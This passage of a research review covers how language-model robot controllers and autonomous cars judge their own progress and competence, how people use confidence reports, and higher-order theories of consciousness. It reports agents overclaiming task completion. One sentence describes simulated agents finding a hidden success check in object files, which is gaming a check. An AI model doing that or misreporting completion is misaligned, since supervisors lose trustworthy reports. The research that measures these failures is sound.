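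With each judgment, the model stated the probability that the judgment was correct. For a forecast, this equals the probability of success only when the model predicts that the robot will meet every requirement. The model usually made that prediction, and in about 80% of consecutive pairs of reports it did so both times.

#### Overstated progress

Late in the tasks, all eight models overstated their current progress, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points on average. For a task with five requirements, an overstatement of 20 points means counting one unmet requirement as met. Early reports were more accurate, perhaps because they were easier. At the start of a task, "nothing done yet" is usually right, whereas later the model has to check whether new actions worked and whether earlier results still hold.

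Forecasts changed in the opposite direction. The models first predicted almost complete success and lowered their predictions as the attempt went on, but even their retrospective assessments generally overstated what the robot had achieved. GPT-6.1 Terra, nominally a weaker model than GPT-6.1 Sol, did more of the tasks, and its estimates of its progress and prospects were more accurate.

Stated confidence was also generally too high. Gemini 3.8 Flash's stated confidence about its current progress averaged 96% to 97% at every stage. The other seven models' confidence fell late in the task, but their accuracy fell more.

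#### Telling right judgments from wrong ones

Confidence still separated right judgments from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 53% to 93% when Yang and colleagues pooled reports from all the tasks. They also computed AUROC within each attempt and averaged the results.

| Model | Progress: pooled | Progress: within attempts | Change: pooled | Change: within attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 93.4% | 95.3% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
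| GPT-6 Luna | 88.9% | 79.8% | 74.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.7% | 85.5% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.4% | 81.1% | 61.0% | 53.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.9% | 82.2% | 64.1% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.5% | 86.3% | 65.5% | 63.2% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 70.9% | 70.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.3% | 56.3% | 53.5% | 49.7% |

The within-attempt figures are more informative because differences in difficulty between tasks can't affect them. The agents that Hathidara trained, for instance, mainly learned which tasks they would fail rather than which attempts would fail. But the within-attempt figures for progress could still partly reflect the step number, because accuracy and the confidence of seven of the eight models both fell late in the task.

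Fitting a curve to the stated confidence reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for every model and every kind of judgment. In the most extreme case, Gemini's judgments of change, ECE fell from 20.4% to 0.03%, but only because the curve gave every report almost the same confidence, close to the model's average accuracy.

### How a false report of progress spoils the forecast

In one attempt, the robot had to find some bread, eat it and then lie down. The simulator made it drop the bread. The model inferred from the empty hand that the robot had finished eating, and reported progress with 88% confidence. The bread was clearly visible on the floor, and the robot's hunger level hadn't changed.

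A mistake like this makes the task look closer to completion than it is. If the robot has eaten the bread, it only has to lie down, so success seems likely. The false report also goes into the log that the model reads in the next round, so it can affect later judgments.

The averages in EmbodiedMonitor fit this account. After a false report of progress, models that kept the same forecast became more confident in it, though less than after a true report. When models changed their forecast while making a false report, the share of requirements they expected to meet rose by 30.6 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Changing a forecast usually made it more accurate, and over all revisions accuracy rose by 36 to 59 points, depending on the model.

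But the models gave their progress report and their forecast in the same round, from the same information. One misreading of the scene could have caused both errors, so these figures don't show that the false report itself made the forecast worse. Researchers could test this by inserting a false report into the log and leaving everything else unchanged.

Models made false reports of progress for different reasons. With GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek, about 70% of them came from counting an action on the wrong object. One robot that was supposed to eat bread ate an aubergine instead, and the model reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress. GPT-6.1 Terra more often acted on the right object but overlooked a condition that it hadn't met yet. (GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models in the test, sorted the errors into these categories using the researchers' criteria.)

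Models also failed to report lost progress. DeepSeek correctly reported progress when its robot picked up a mop, but when the robot then dropped the mop, the model reported that nothing had changed. It stated 99% confidence in both reports.

### Declaring the task finished

A robot working alone has to decide when to stop, and by stopping it usually claims that the task is done. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which controlled robot arms through coding agents. Reaching the goal didn't end an attempt, so the agent had to recognise success. The agents claimed to have completed the task at the end of more than 70% of failed attempts.

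One cause may be that an agent treats a finished movement as a finished task. An arm can reach exactly the position its program specified even after the object has slipped out of the gripper. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found failures of this kind in *CodeActionBench*. Their best system, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex, succeeded in 73.3% of attempts.

*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) investigated what the planners were missing by having ten models choose steps for 870 simulated household tasks. The same software carried out every model's steps and returned images, but never reported whether a step had worked. Between 30% and 55% of failed attempts ended because the model stopped too early. Telling the models whether their last action had worked raised success rates by 6.8 to 12.4 points, while giving them the true state of every visible object raised success rates by only 2.1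 to 3.6 points. This suggests that judging the effects of actions was a bigger problem than recognising objects, though Wei and colleagues caution that the two hints contain different amounts of information.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) points out that a model may falsely claim completion because it has misjudged the scene or because it uses "done" as a default way to end an attempt, and that its behaviour alone doesn't show which. Some models also fail to report success. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 attempts but didn't report it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead.

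### Giving the planner a description of its robot

A general model may not have learned anything about the particular robot it controls. It may plan a grasp that the arm can't reach, or rely on a sensor the robot doesn't have. Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) address this in *iAm.md* with a text file that describes the robot. An agent creates the file from the robot's design data and running software, and the planner reads it before starting work. The file lists the robot's joints, sensors and available commands, with "unknown" wherever the evidence is inconclusive.

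The file also separates the success of a command from its physical result. On the simulated robot in the study, a success message from the gripper means only that its fingers moved as commanded. No sensor can confirm that the gripper is still holding the object, so the file lists this as unknown. This gives a planner a reason to look for the object before reporting a successful pickup.

Guarino and colleagues asked an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program that would pick up a drinks can and put it on a sofa. With the file, the agent took 50.4 minutes to produce a program that passed an independent check, and 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp the can succeeded. Without the file, it had no working program when the 110-minute limit ran out, and all 19 of its grasps failed. The agent with the file then took another 94.5 minutes to adapt its program for moving a cube across a table.

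These results come from one simulated robot, with a single run for each condition, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. They also measure how much the description helped the agent build a program, not how accurately it judged its own abilities. A test of self-assessment would include tasks the robot can't do and count how often the agent declined them.

*META-Robot* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds self-assessment into each action. Along with its program, the agent writes true-or-false checks, such as "contact detected" or "cloth elevated", which the software evaluates before and after each action. If a required check fails, the agent rewrites the faulty part of the program and tries again. It saves the checks and repairs that work and can reuse them in later tasks.

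Some checks use the robot's proprioception, the readings from its own joints and motors. Three opaque bottles may look identical, for example, but the empty one puts less load on the arm. When the robot reaches for a thin towel, a change in torque indicates that the gripper has touched the table. On a real robot, META-Robot succeeded in 44 of 56 trials across seven tasks, including all eight trials of finding the empty bottle. It folded a towel in five of eight trials with proprioception and in none without it.

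Removing the checks lowered success by 9 to 20 points in all six groups of simulated tasks. Because this also removed the repairs that the checks triggered, the drop doesn't show how often the checks were right. Feng and colleagues don't measure the checks' calibration either. The same agent writes the program and the checks, so it could make the same mistake in both. For instance, if it wrongly assumed that a closed gripper always holds something, its check would pass on an empty gripper.

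### Where a correct report comes from

EmbodiedMonitor gives the model the camera image, the text record and the log together, so a correct report doesn't reveal which of these the model used, or whether it relied on some internal state that tracks how reliable its earlier judgments were. For example, a robot could correctly report that it hasn't eaten the bread because the image shows the bread on the floor, or because the log shows that the robot picked the bread up but never ate it. Even the robot's posture and hunger reach the model as text, which any other model could read equally well.

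EmbodiedMonitor has each model assess only its own attempts. It would be useful to also give one model's images and log to a different model and see whether it judges the attempt just as accurately. RUIBench comes closer to this comparison, with a fresh judge that received only the final images and caught most of the agents' false claims of completion. The evidence of failure was therefore often visible in those images, yet the agents had reached the wrong answer despite their longer involvement in the task.

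SCOPER includes a different test, in which Wei and colleagues replaced every image with a black one. No model then succeeded on more than 7.4% of the tasks, but GPT-6 Astra still carried out 41.5% of the actions in a reference solution, compared with 70.5% with the original images. The instruction and the log were enough for it to work out much of the procedure, and they might also be enough for it to write a plausible progress report. However, the test did not measure how accurately the models reported on the tasks.

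*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a study in which agents in a simulator read object files that a physical robot couldn't have accessed, and found the hidden success check within a single session. An agent that finds this check can report its results perfectly without assessing its own performance.

The source of a model's stated confidence is equally hard to trace. In EmbodiedMonitor, models generally became more confident when an object they needed first came into view, and less confident after an error message. Both changes are sensible, but an outside observer with the same image and log could adjust their confidence in the same way. Separating the possible sources would require an experiment that varies one while holding the others fixed, as researchers try to do when they test whether animals monitor their own memory or perception.

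## How people use a robot's self-assessment, in experiments and in service

A robot's confidence report helps a supervisor only if it leads to a better decision, such as taking over before a failure or leaving a capable robot alone. Even an accurate report won't help if the supervisor draws the wrong conclusion from it or has no time to respond.

### From the estimate to the decision

Norton and colleagues describe the exchange between robot and person as a loop with four stages, and suggest measurements for each.

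- **The robot assesses its proficiency.** Evaluators can compare predicted with actual finishing times, or record how long before a failure the robot predicted it. They can also plot how the robot's accuracy on the tasks it accepts changes as it turns more tasks down.
- **The robot communicates the result.** Here the measurements cover the message itself: how detailed it is, how much clutter it contains and how long it takes to deliver.
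- **The person works out what it means.** The person has to perceive the message, comprehend it, and use it to plan ahead, which Norton and colleagues call projection. Evaluators can ask the person to repeat the message, count follow-up questions, and note whether the person then changes the robot's orders or its surroundings.
- **The robot perceives the person's response.** It can count corrections and interventions, or estimate the person's workload and trust. It may then reassess the task or explain itself differently.

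The person's actions, such as moving an obstacle out of the robot's way, therefore give the evaluator evidence of whether the person understood the warning and give the robot feedback.

Projection can go wrong even when the person understands the robot's warning. In one example from Norton and colleagues, a robot warns that it will probably fail to pick up a large screw, so the person stands the screw upright. This doesn't help, because the screw is too big for the gripper. The person believed the robot's low confidence but guessed the wrong reason for it. A probability alone does nothing to prevent this mistake, but an explanation might.

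Some of these metrics also measure agreement rather than accuracy. *Congruity*, for instance, is how closely the person's expectations match the robot's, so it can be high when both are wrong, as when a supervisor trusts an overconfident robot. Experiments therefore need to record how the task turned out as well as what people believed.

In these experiments, *trust*, *reliance* and *team performance* don't always change together. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance is how much of the work people leave to the robot. Someone may distrust a robot and still let it drive because steering by hand is tiring.

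### Early experiments on trust

The University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon ran a series of experiments on trust in the early 2010s. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) made a robot less reliable during different parts of a run. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, how often and when they switched between levels of autonomy, and how they rated their own performance. Trust was more closely related to the participants' own actions than to the robot's performance, so a trust score may be a poor guide to what someone has learned about the robot.

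In 2013, researchers usually measured people's trust in a robot once, after the run. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues pointed out in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013) that this hides changes during the run and gives too much weight to its beginning and end. They also noted that little was known about how a robot's confidence feedback affects trust and control from moment to moment, and designed an experiment to study this.

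According to the project's report, available on the research-grant database Grantome, feedback about the robot's status can improve trust but adds to the operator's workload. The project also found that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation. If trust can rise because people are less aware, an increase in trust doesn't by itself show that a confidence report is working.

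In an online study reported in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues), people preferred a robot that assesses its performance and reports its failures. This preference is a reason to expect people to accept such robots, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions with them.

### Reports given before a task

Israelsen and colleagues describe a test of their self-confidence scores in which people supervised a simulated doughnut truck and approved or cancelled its deliveries. Only some participants saw the truck's scores, and the effect on trust was small. In a later paper, some of the same researchers call the results for trust and performance promising but preliminary.

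*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) is the most informative experiment on reports given in advance. Each of its 155 participants, recruited online, had to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long and 8 wide. The map showed the goal and the obstacles near the robot, but unexplored areas were dark. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control, or abort, at any moment. Debris could knock the robot off course under automatic control, and a crater ended the task in either mode.

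In some tasks, a sentence above the map gave the robot's confidence, for example "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." The study varied three things:

- **The report.** Some participants got *informed* reports, which the robot computed from 100 simulated runs using the outcome score from its planning model. Others got *random* reports, with one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good" picked by chance.
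- **The driving.** Some participants had a skilled robot that followed its best policy. Others had an erratic one that followed the policy half the time and otherwise moved at random.
- **Whether there was a report at all.** Every participant also did some tasks without one.

The table shows the main effects. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, and Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, expressed in standard deviations.

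| Comparison | Task failures | Trust in the robot's reliability | Trust in its capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled robot instead of erratic robot | Fewer (V = 0.35) | Higher (d = 1.0) | Higher (d = 1.13) |
| Informed report instead of no report | Fewer (V = 0.22) | No significant change | No significant change |

#### Performance

Informed reports reduced failures, but the effect may be smaller than the table suggests. Conlon and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks, which gives a Cramér's V of about 0.15, not 0.22. Their test also treats every task as independent, although each person did about eight, so it overstates how certain the result is.

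Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so some of the reduction in failures may come from cancelled missions rather than from more robots reaching the goal. Cancelling is sensible if the robot would otherwise have driven into a crater, and the dispatcher of the doughnut truck needs to be able to do it, but it does not make the team better at the task.

#### Trust

The robot's driving affected people's trust far more than its reports did. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have measured what people thought of the robot's driving, not how well they thought it assessed itself.

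Honest reports might leave average trust unchanged even if they improved every individual judgment, because a report of "very bad" confidence should make people trust the robot less on that task, and a report of "very good" should make them trust it more. In *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, a companion paper on an online navigation study, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) did find increased trust, along with better performance and better-informed choices of autonomy level. The two papers thus agree about performance, but the evidence on trust is mixed.

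#### Reliance

To measure reliance, the researchers counted moves:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) ÷ (robot's moves + person's moves).

If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the control proportion is (30 − 10) ÷ 40, or 0.5. It ranges from −1, when the person makes every move, to 1, when the robot does.

Participants left significantly more of the driving to the robot after informed reports of "good" or "very good" confidence than after "bad" or "very bad" ones. They still sometimes used automatic control after the worst reports, and Conlon and colleagues suggest studying whether people are biased towards automation.

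The payment scheme offers a simpler explanation. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for every manual move. Driving 30 squares by hand therefore used up 3 points and left 2. Letting the robot drive left 5 × (1 − p) points on average, where p is the chance of failure, and this is more than 2 whenever p is below 60%. Assuming manual driving was perfectly safe, a participant who wanted the bonus should still have let even a fairly unreliable robot drive.

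### When the robot's confidence is wrong

People tended to follow the random reports even though they were worthless as self-assessments, handing over control after a high report and taking it back after a low one. This is the study's most important result for anyone who plans to show confidence reports to supervisors. A report's influence on people's behaviour doesn't depend on its accuracy, at least over a few short tasks in which most of the map is dark and people have little else to go on.

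It is less clear how much harm the wrong reports did, because Conlon and colleagues left them out of their statistical tests of failures and trust, but the game's scoring rules give some idea. Someone who trusts an overconfident report and leaves a 30-square trip to a robot that then falls into a crater ends with 0 points, instead of the 2 that careful manual driving would have earned. Someone who trusts an underconfident report and drives the same trip by hand, when the robot would have succeeded, ends with 2 points instead of 5. Underconfidence therefore loses more points in this game. In search and rescue, where losing a robot can end the mission, overconfidence is likely to be the worse mistake, and people might be more suspicious of the same report.

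Some of the "informed" reports may also have been wrong. According to the paper, the robot computed them by simulating its best policy. If it did this even for the erratic robots, the reports greatly overstated how well those robots drove. The benefit of an accurate report could then be larger than the measured effect, which combines both kinds of robot.

Random errors also differ from the errors of current systems. Language models that run robots generally overstate their progress. A supervisor could in principle learn to discount reports that are always too high, but could only ignore labels chosen at random. To test whether people do learn to discount an overconfident robot's reports, an experiment would have to give them many tasks with the same robot and show them each result.

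The harm from a false impression probably also depends on what people expected beforehand. Steinfeld and Goodrich (2020), in *Assessing, Explaining, and Conveying Robot Proficiency for Human-Robot Teaming*, cite significant evidence that setting people's expectations accurately is critical, especially when a robot is less proficient than they expect.

### Reports that change during a task

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir built a wheeled robot that updates its self-assessment when its surroundings stop matching its model.

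1. Before leaving, the robot simulates the trip ten times and reports its confidence of arriving on time. It also stores where it expects to be at each moment, as an average position and a spread.
2. Every second, it compares its actual position with the stored prediction and computes a *surprise index*. This is the total probability, under the prediction, of all readings less likely than the one it got. An index near 1 means that the reading was expected, and an index near 0 means that it was very surprising.
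3. It does this separately for each coordinate and keeps the lowest value.
4. If that value is below a threshold, it simulates the rest of the trip from its present position, with any newly detected obstacles added to the model, and reports its new confidence.

Suppose the robot predicts that it will be 10 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but it is only 8 metres along. On a bell curve, the chance of being more than two standard deviations off in either direction is about 4.6%, so the index is 0.046. If the threshold is 0.05, the robot would reassess because the index is below it.

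The index gives FaMSeC a working version of its model-validity factor, but it needs readings taken during the attempt. A low index shows only that something unexpected has happened, so a robot well ahead of schedule would also get one. The new simulations would then probably raise the robot's confidence, which is useful because a supervisor may want to give a robot more freedom as well as less.

The researchers tested the index in simulation and on a real robot, with 20 runs per condition in each. In the simulator, the unexpected rough ground was a zone of slow, noisy movement, and the unexpected obstacle was a wall. In the laboratory, the researchers used sandbags for the rough ground and a large cardboard box for the obstacle. The table shows the average index.

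| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| The model includes the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unexpected rough ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle | 0.08 | 0.26 |

#### Choosing the threshold

Computing the index took about 3 milliseconds and a full reassessment about 46 seconds, so the robot can check for surprises constantly but can't constantly reassess. In simulated tests of seven thresholds, higher thresholds made the reported confidence more accurate (a correlation of −0.75 between threshold and error) but took up more of the task time (a correlation of 0.86).

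"Accurate" here means only that the report was up to date, not that it correctly predicted whether the robot would arrive. The researchers measured error by comparing each report with the confidence the robot would have computed if it had reassessed at every step.

Conlon and colleagues suggest that the best threshold depends on the mission. A rover on Mars might use a high threshold to catch unexpected events early, while a food-delivery robot in San Francisco might use a low one to avoid needless delays from excessive caution.

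#### Tests with a supervisor

The 2024 paper includes ten demonstration runs with a human supervisor. In each run, someone put a box in the robot's path, and the robot couldn't plan a way around it. The robot stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it past the box remotely and handed back control. The robot then reassessed, reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip by itself.

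The demonstration shows that the system works end to end, but not that the reports improve decisions. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what the robot would do, and there were no runs without reports for comparison. The robot also stops automatically when something blocks its path, so a supervisor with access to its camera would probably have noticed the problem anyway. A better test would use a fault that is hard to see on video, such as a slowly failing wheel.

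Later studies have come closer to realistic supervision. In *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 people did other tasks while working with a real robot that updated its forecast. The other tasks are an important addition because people who look away from a robot need to know when to look back, whereas they may need no report at all if they watch it continuously. The project page describes the study's design, and the results are still to come. Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues (2025) used the approach at the Mars Desert Research Station in *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration*.

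### Requests for help during a power cut

Driverless taxis already divide work between software and remote staff. Waymo has a team of "fleet response" agents who respond to its cars, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis. A power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025 put this arrangement under unusual strain. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

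Waymo gave its own explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may occasionally request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the number of requests rose sharply. Staff fell behind, and in some cases the delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo then paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

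Waymo doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays. An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow, even if every request is reasonable. Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, 12 requests arrive per minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

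It is unclear whether the requests reflected any self-assessment. Waymo says it set up its "confirmation protocols" out of caution when its service was new. Such a protocol could depend on a confidence estimate that the car computes at each intersection, or it could be a fixed rule about certain situations. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Fortune (2025) that developers usually program autonomous vehicles to stop and ask for remote assistance when unsure what to do. He thought the cars' software had not failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

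#### Asking less often

Waymo's main technical remedy was to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders. The company said its confirmation rules had worked in smaller power cuts and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

Whether fewer requests make the car less safe depends on how often the staff disagreed with it. If they approved its choice 999 times out of 1,000, the checks added little except delay. But if they stopped a dangerous turn one time in 50, removing the checks could lead to deaths. Waymo's account doesn't include this rate, which would be the most useful figure for judging the change.

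The burden of a request for help also depends on how many other cars are asking. The campus delivery robot that learned when to seek approval planned with a penalty for its supervisor's effort, but it did not share that supervisor with other robots. In a fleet, one more request adds almost no burden when staff are idle, but during a backlog it makes every later request wait longer. A rule for when to ask that suits an ordinary day can therefore be far too cautious in an emergency.

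### When a car doesn't ask for help

In San Francisco, cars that had asked for help held up traffic while they waited. A car can also make the opposite mistake and drive where it shouldn't, such as into a road closed for construction.

This behaviour alone doesn't establish machine overconfidence, because it doesn't show what the software had estimated. A car might enter a closed road because it failed to recognise the closure, or because it recognised the closure and judged the road passable. It might also do so without computing any estimate of its own competence. These possibilities call for different repairs, and better calibration would help only if the software had produced a confidence estimate.

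A car can drive well on average and still be unable to recognise the rare situations in which it needs help. Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety, but that record describes how well its cars drive overall, not how well they recognise those situations.

### One robot's report or a whole fleet's requests

In their experiments, Conlon and colleagues knew exactly how well each simulated robot could drive, assigned reports at random and could compare people who had reports with people who didn't. But each participant had only one robot and could respond to it immediately, and they lost no bonus points for waiting. In San Francisco, waiting was the main problem, but the public record has no comparison group, and most of the details come from the company whose cars were involved.

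The measurements Norton and colleagues propose also start from one person and one robot, although they say the measurements apply to larger teams too. In a fleet, though, one event can make many robots need help at once and also cut them off from the people who would provide it. The San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block streets in an earthquake, flood or fire. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now demand some proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

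An experiment could reproduce part of this cheaply. Each participant could supervise twenty simulated cars while half of the traffic lights fail at once, and the cars could ask for help more readily in some groups of participants than in others. The researchers could then measure both collisions and delays, and see whether people start approving requests without checking them as the queue of requests grows.

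Such an experiment would also need a rule for which cars get help first. When staff can answer only some of the requests, putting the cars in most trouble at the front of the queue matters more than whether each car's stated confidence is exactly right. Even a perfect ranking by confidence might not be enough. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A car stuck behind another may be fully able to drive on, and staff couldn't tell from its estimate of its own ability which car to move.

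## What higher-order theories of consciousness require

Higher-order theories of consciousness are about whether a system represents its own mental states. This is a different question from whether a robot's estimate of its competence is accurate and arrives in time, which is what a dispatcher needs.

Higher-order theories try to explain why some mental states are conscious and others aren't. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, starts from the common-sense observation that nobody counts a mental state as conscious if the person who has it is completely unaware of it. Philosophers call this the *transitivity principle*. Almost all higher-order theories explain this awareness by a second mental state that represents the first. For example, someone who sees a red dot has a first-order representation of the dot. According to these theories, the seeing is conscious only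 if the person also represents the seeing in some suitable way, such as by having the thought "I am seeing a red dot".

The main reason for adding a second state is that people can perceive things unconsciously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives the example of drivers who "come to" after driving on autopilot. They must have been seeing the road, or they would have crashed. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the primary visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can reach for objects there with at least about 80% of normal accuracy. Perception guides action in these cases without being conscious, so higher-order theorists conclude that consciousness requires more than perception. Some first-order theorists reply that conscious perceptions are the ones available to belief and thought,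 while unconscious ones only guide movement.

Most higher-order theorists also require that the awareness not come from conscious inference. For example, a patient who concludes from a session with a psychiatrist that he wants to kill his boss may believe it without feeling the desire.

### What each version requires

The versions differ in what the higher-order state has to represent. This is roughly its content when someone sees a red dot:

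| Version | Content of the higher-order state |
|---|---|
| Higher-order thought | I am seeing a red dot |
| Inner sense | The experience of red, in fine detail |
| Higher-order state space | Something is present |
| Perceptual reality monitoring | This visual signal reflects the world right now |
| Higher-order representation of a representation | The red dot again, perhaps in another format |

#### Thoughts and inner perceptions

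Rosenthal's version requires a thought that consists of concepts and actually occurs. This thought is usually unconscious itself. Peter Carruthers proposed that a disposition to have the thought is enough, but Rosenthal doubts that a disposition alone could make anyone aware of anything. In Uriah Kriegel's version, the awareness is part of the state that it makes the person aware of.

Rosenthal's theory requires a thought that one is in a particular mental state, and that thought doesn't need to include a rating. An estimate such as "this signal is 80% reliable" isn't enough, because it only rates a signal.

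Inner-sense theories, which David Armstrong and William Lycan defended, replace the higher-order thought with something like perception. An inner faculty scans a person's perceptions and represents them in just as much detail, without using concepts. A single reliability figure would leave out nearly all of this detail. Pain and internal touch do not count as inner sense, because they detect the state of the body and are therefore first-order senses. By the same definition, a robot's joint sensors are first-order too. Rosenthal objects that there is no sense organ for perceiving one's own perceptions, so the comparison with perception may be little more than a metaphor.

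#### Whether anything is there

Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, requires much less detail. In this model the brain infers two things from the same sensory data X: what is out there, W, and whether anything is there at all, A. The awareness state A is just a probability that something is present. It comes from adding up over everything that might be there:

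P(A | X) ∝ P(A) Σ P(W | A) P(X | W).

Suppose a faint striped pattern appears half the time, tilted left or right equally often, and the brain gets one noisy reading for each tilt. In one of Fleming's simulations, the average readings are (1.5, 0.5) for a left tilt, (0.5, 1.5) for a right tilt and (0.5, 0.5) for no pattern, each with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of (2, 2) then mean a 73% chance that a pattern is present but give no clue to its tilt. Readings of (1.4, 0) mean only a 48% chance that a pattern is present, but an 80% chance that it tilts left if it is. Someone with the second pair of readings might report seeing nothing and still guess the tilt fairly well, somewhat as people with blindsight do.

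The awareness state therefore differs from confidence in an answer and from the estimate of reliability that it takes as an input. Fleming imagines someone in a dark room whose visual activity is the same whether their eyes are open or closed. After a possible faint flash, this person can be sure they saw nothing only if their eyes were closed, because closed eyes supply no useful signal. Fleming presents the model mainly as an account of how people report awareness. On a stronger reading, the higher-order inference is necessary for awareness itself, though Fleming allows that it may not be sufficient.

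#### Whether the signal is real

Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory comes closest to treating an estimate of reliability as enough for consciousness. As Michel explains in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, neurons that normally represent a face or a line can also fire because of noise, memory or expectation, so the brain needs a way to tell which signals are reliable. The theory proposes that a mechanism called the *discriminator* does this.

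1. The discriminator picks up a sensory signal and compares it with the usual level of noise. It may use other cues too, such as whether the signal changes with the person's intentions.
2. It produces a *pointer*, a programmer's term for a symbol that gives the address of stored information without copying it.
3. It adds a tag that classifies the signal. If the red-dot signal is stored at address 101, the output might mean that the signal at 101 matches what is out there at the moment, or that the brain produced it without any outside cause.
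4. The belief system follows the pointer, finds the red dot and acquires a strong disposition to believe that a red dot is there. This disposition remains even if the person knows that there isn't one.

A reliability score alone would still not meet the requirements of higher-order theories. The output has to refer to a particular perceptual state, classify it as a reading of the present world, and influence a general system for forming beliefs.

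Michel describes a robot that would have all of this. If noise in its colour sensors were mistaken for a reliable signal, it might report that it knows nothing red is there but still has the urge to believe something red is. The robot would also judge colours by how well its sensors can tell them apart, an idea from a separate theory of what experiences feel like. Two surfaces its sensors couldn't distinguish would be the same to it, even if it knew people call one red and the other blue. Michel thinks this design is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would look like.

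Some experiments fit the theory. When researchers injected noise into people's visual cortex, accuracy fell but confidence rose, as would happen if the discriminator were still calibrated to the usual amount of noise. Images that a contact lens holds still on the retina usually fade from view. Michel proposes that the discriminator discards them because real objects don't follow eye movements. The noise experiment is good evidence that people misjudge how noisy their own signals are, but weaker evidence that monitoring those signals makes perception conscious.

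#### The content again

Richard Brown's version of higher-order theory requires the most. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, describe it as the view that the first-order content is also present at the higher level, perhaps in a different format. A tag that marks a signal as reliable can't meet this requirement, because it doesn't contain the signal's content, such as colour or shape.

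Peters and Azimi Asrari compare three of the theories by how many dimensions they give higher-order states. Fleming's awareness state has one, the strength of the signal. Perceptual reality monitoring adds a second, whether the signal comes from the world or from the imagination. Brown's version adds the content. Researchers could therefore in principle test the theories against each other by finding out what the brain's higher-order states encode.

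### Why Rosenthal keeps metacognition separate

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. Rosenthal argues that it differs from higher-order awareness, though the two sound similar, because each can occur without the other.

A person can be aware of a mental state without being able to assess it. Someone may be aware of seeing a shape in the fog but have no idea how much to trust what they see. A person can also monitor a state without being aware of it. In Rosenthal's example, a solution suddenly comes to someone who had stopped thinking about the problem. Unconscious thinking must have led to the solution, and something must have checked the steps for relevance.

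That example depends on a guess about what happened while the person wasn't paying attention, but typing gives firmer evidence. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, cite a finding that typists slow down after a mistake even when they don't consciously notice it. Some process has detected the error without the typist's awareness.

Other evidence connects the two more closely, at least in people. Michel cites studies in which people with blindsight couldn't bet sensibly on their own answers about objects in the blind area, and in which healthy people failed to adjust their confidence to evidence they hadn't consciously seen. Michel's tentative explanation is that the brain reuses the discriminator for confidence ratings. If so, good confidence ratings would be a sign of consciousness in people because of how the human brain happens to work,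 but they would be little evidence of consciousness in a machine that computes confidence in some other way.

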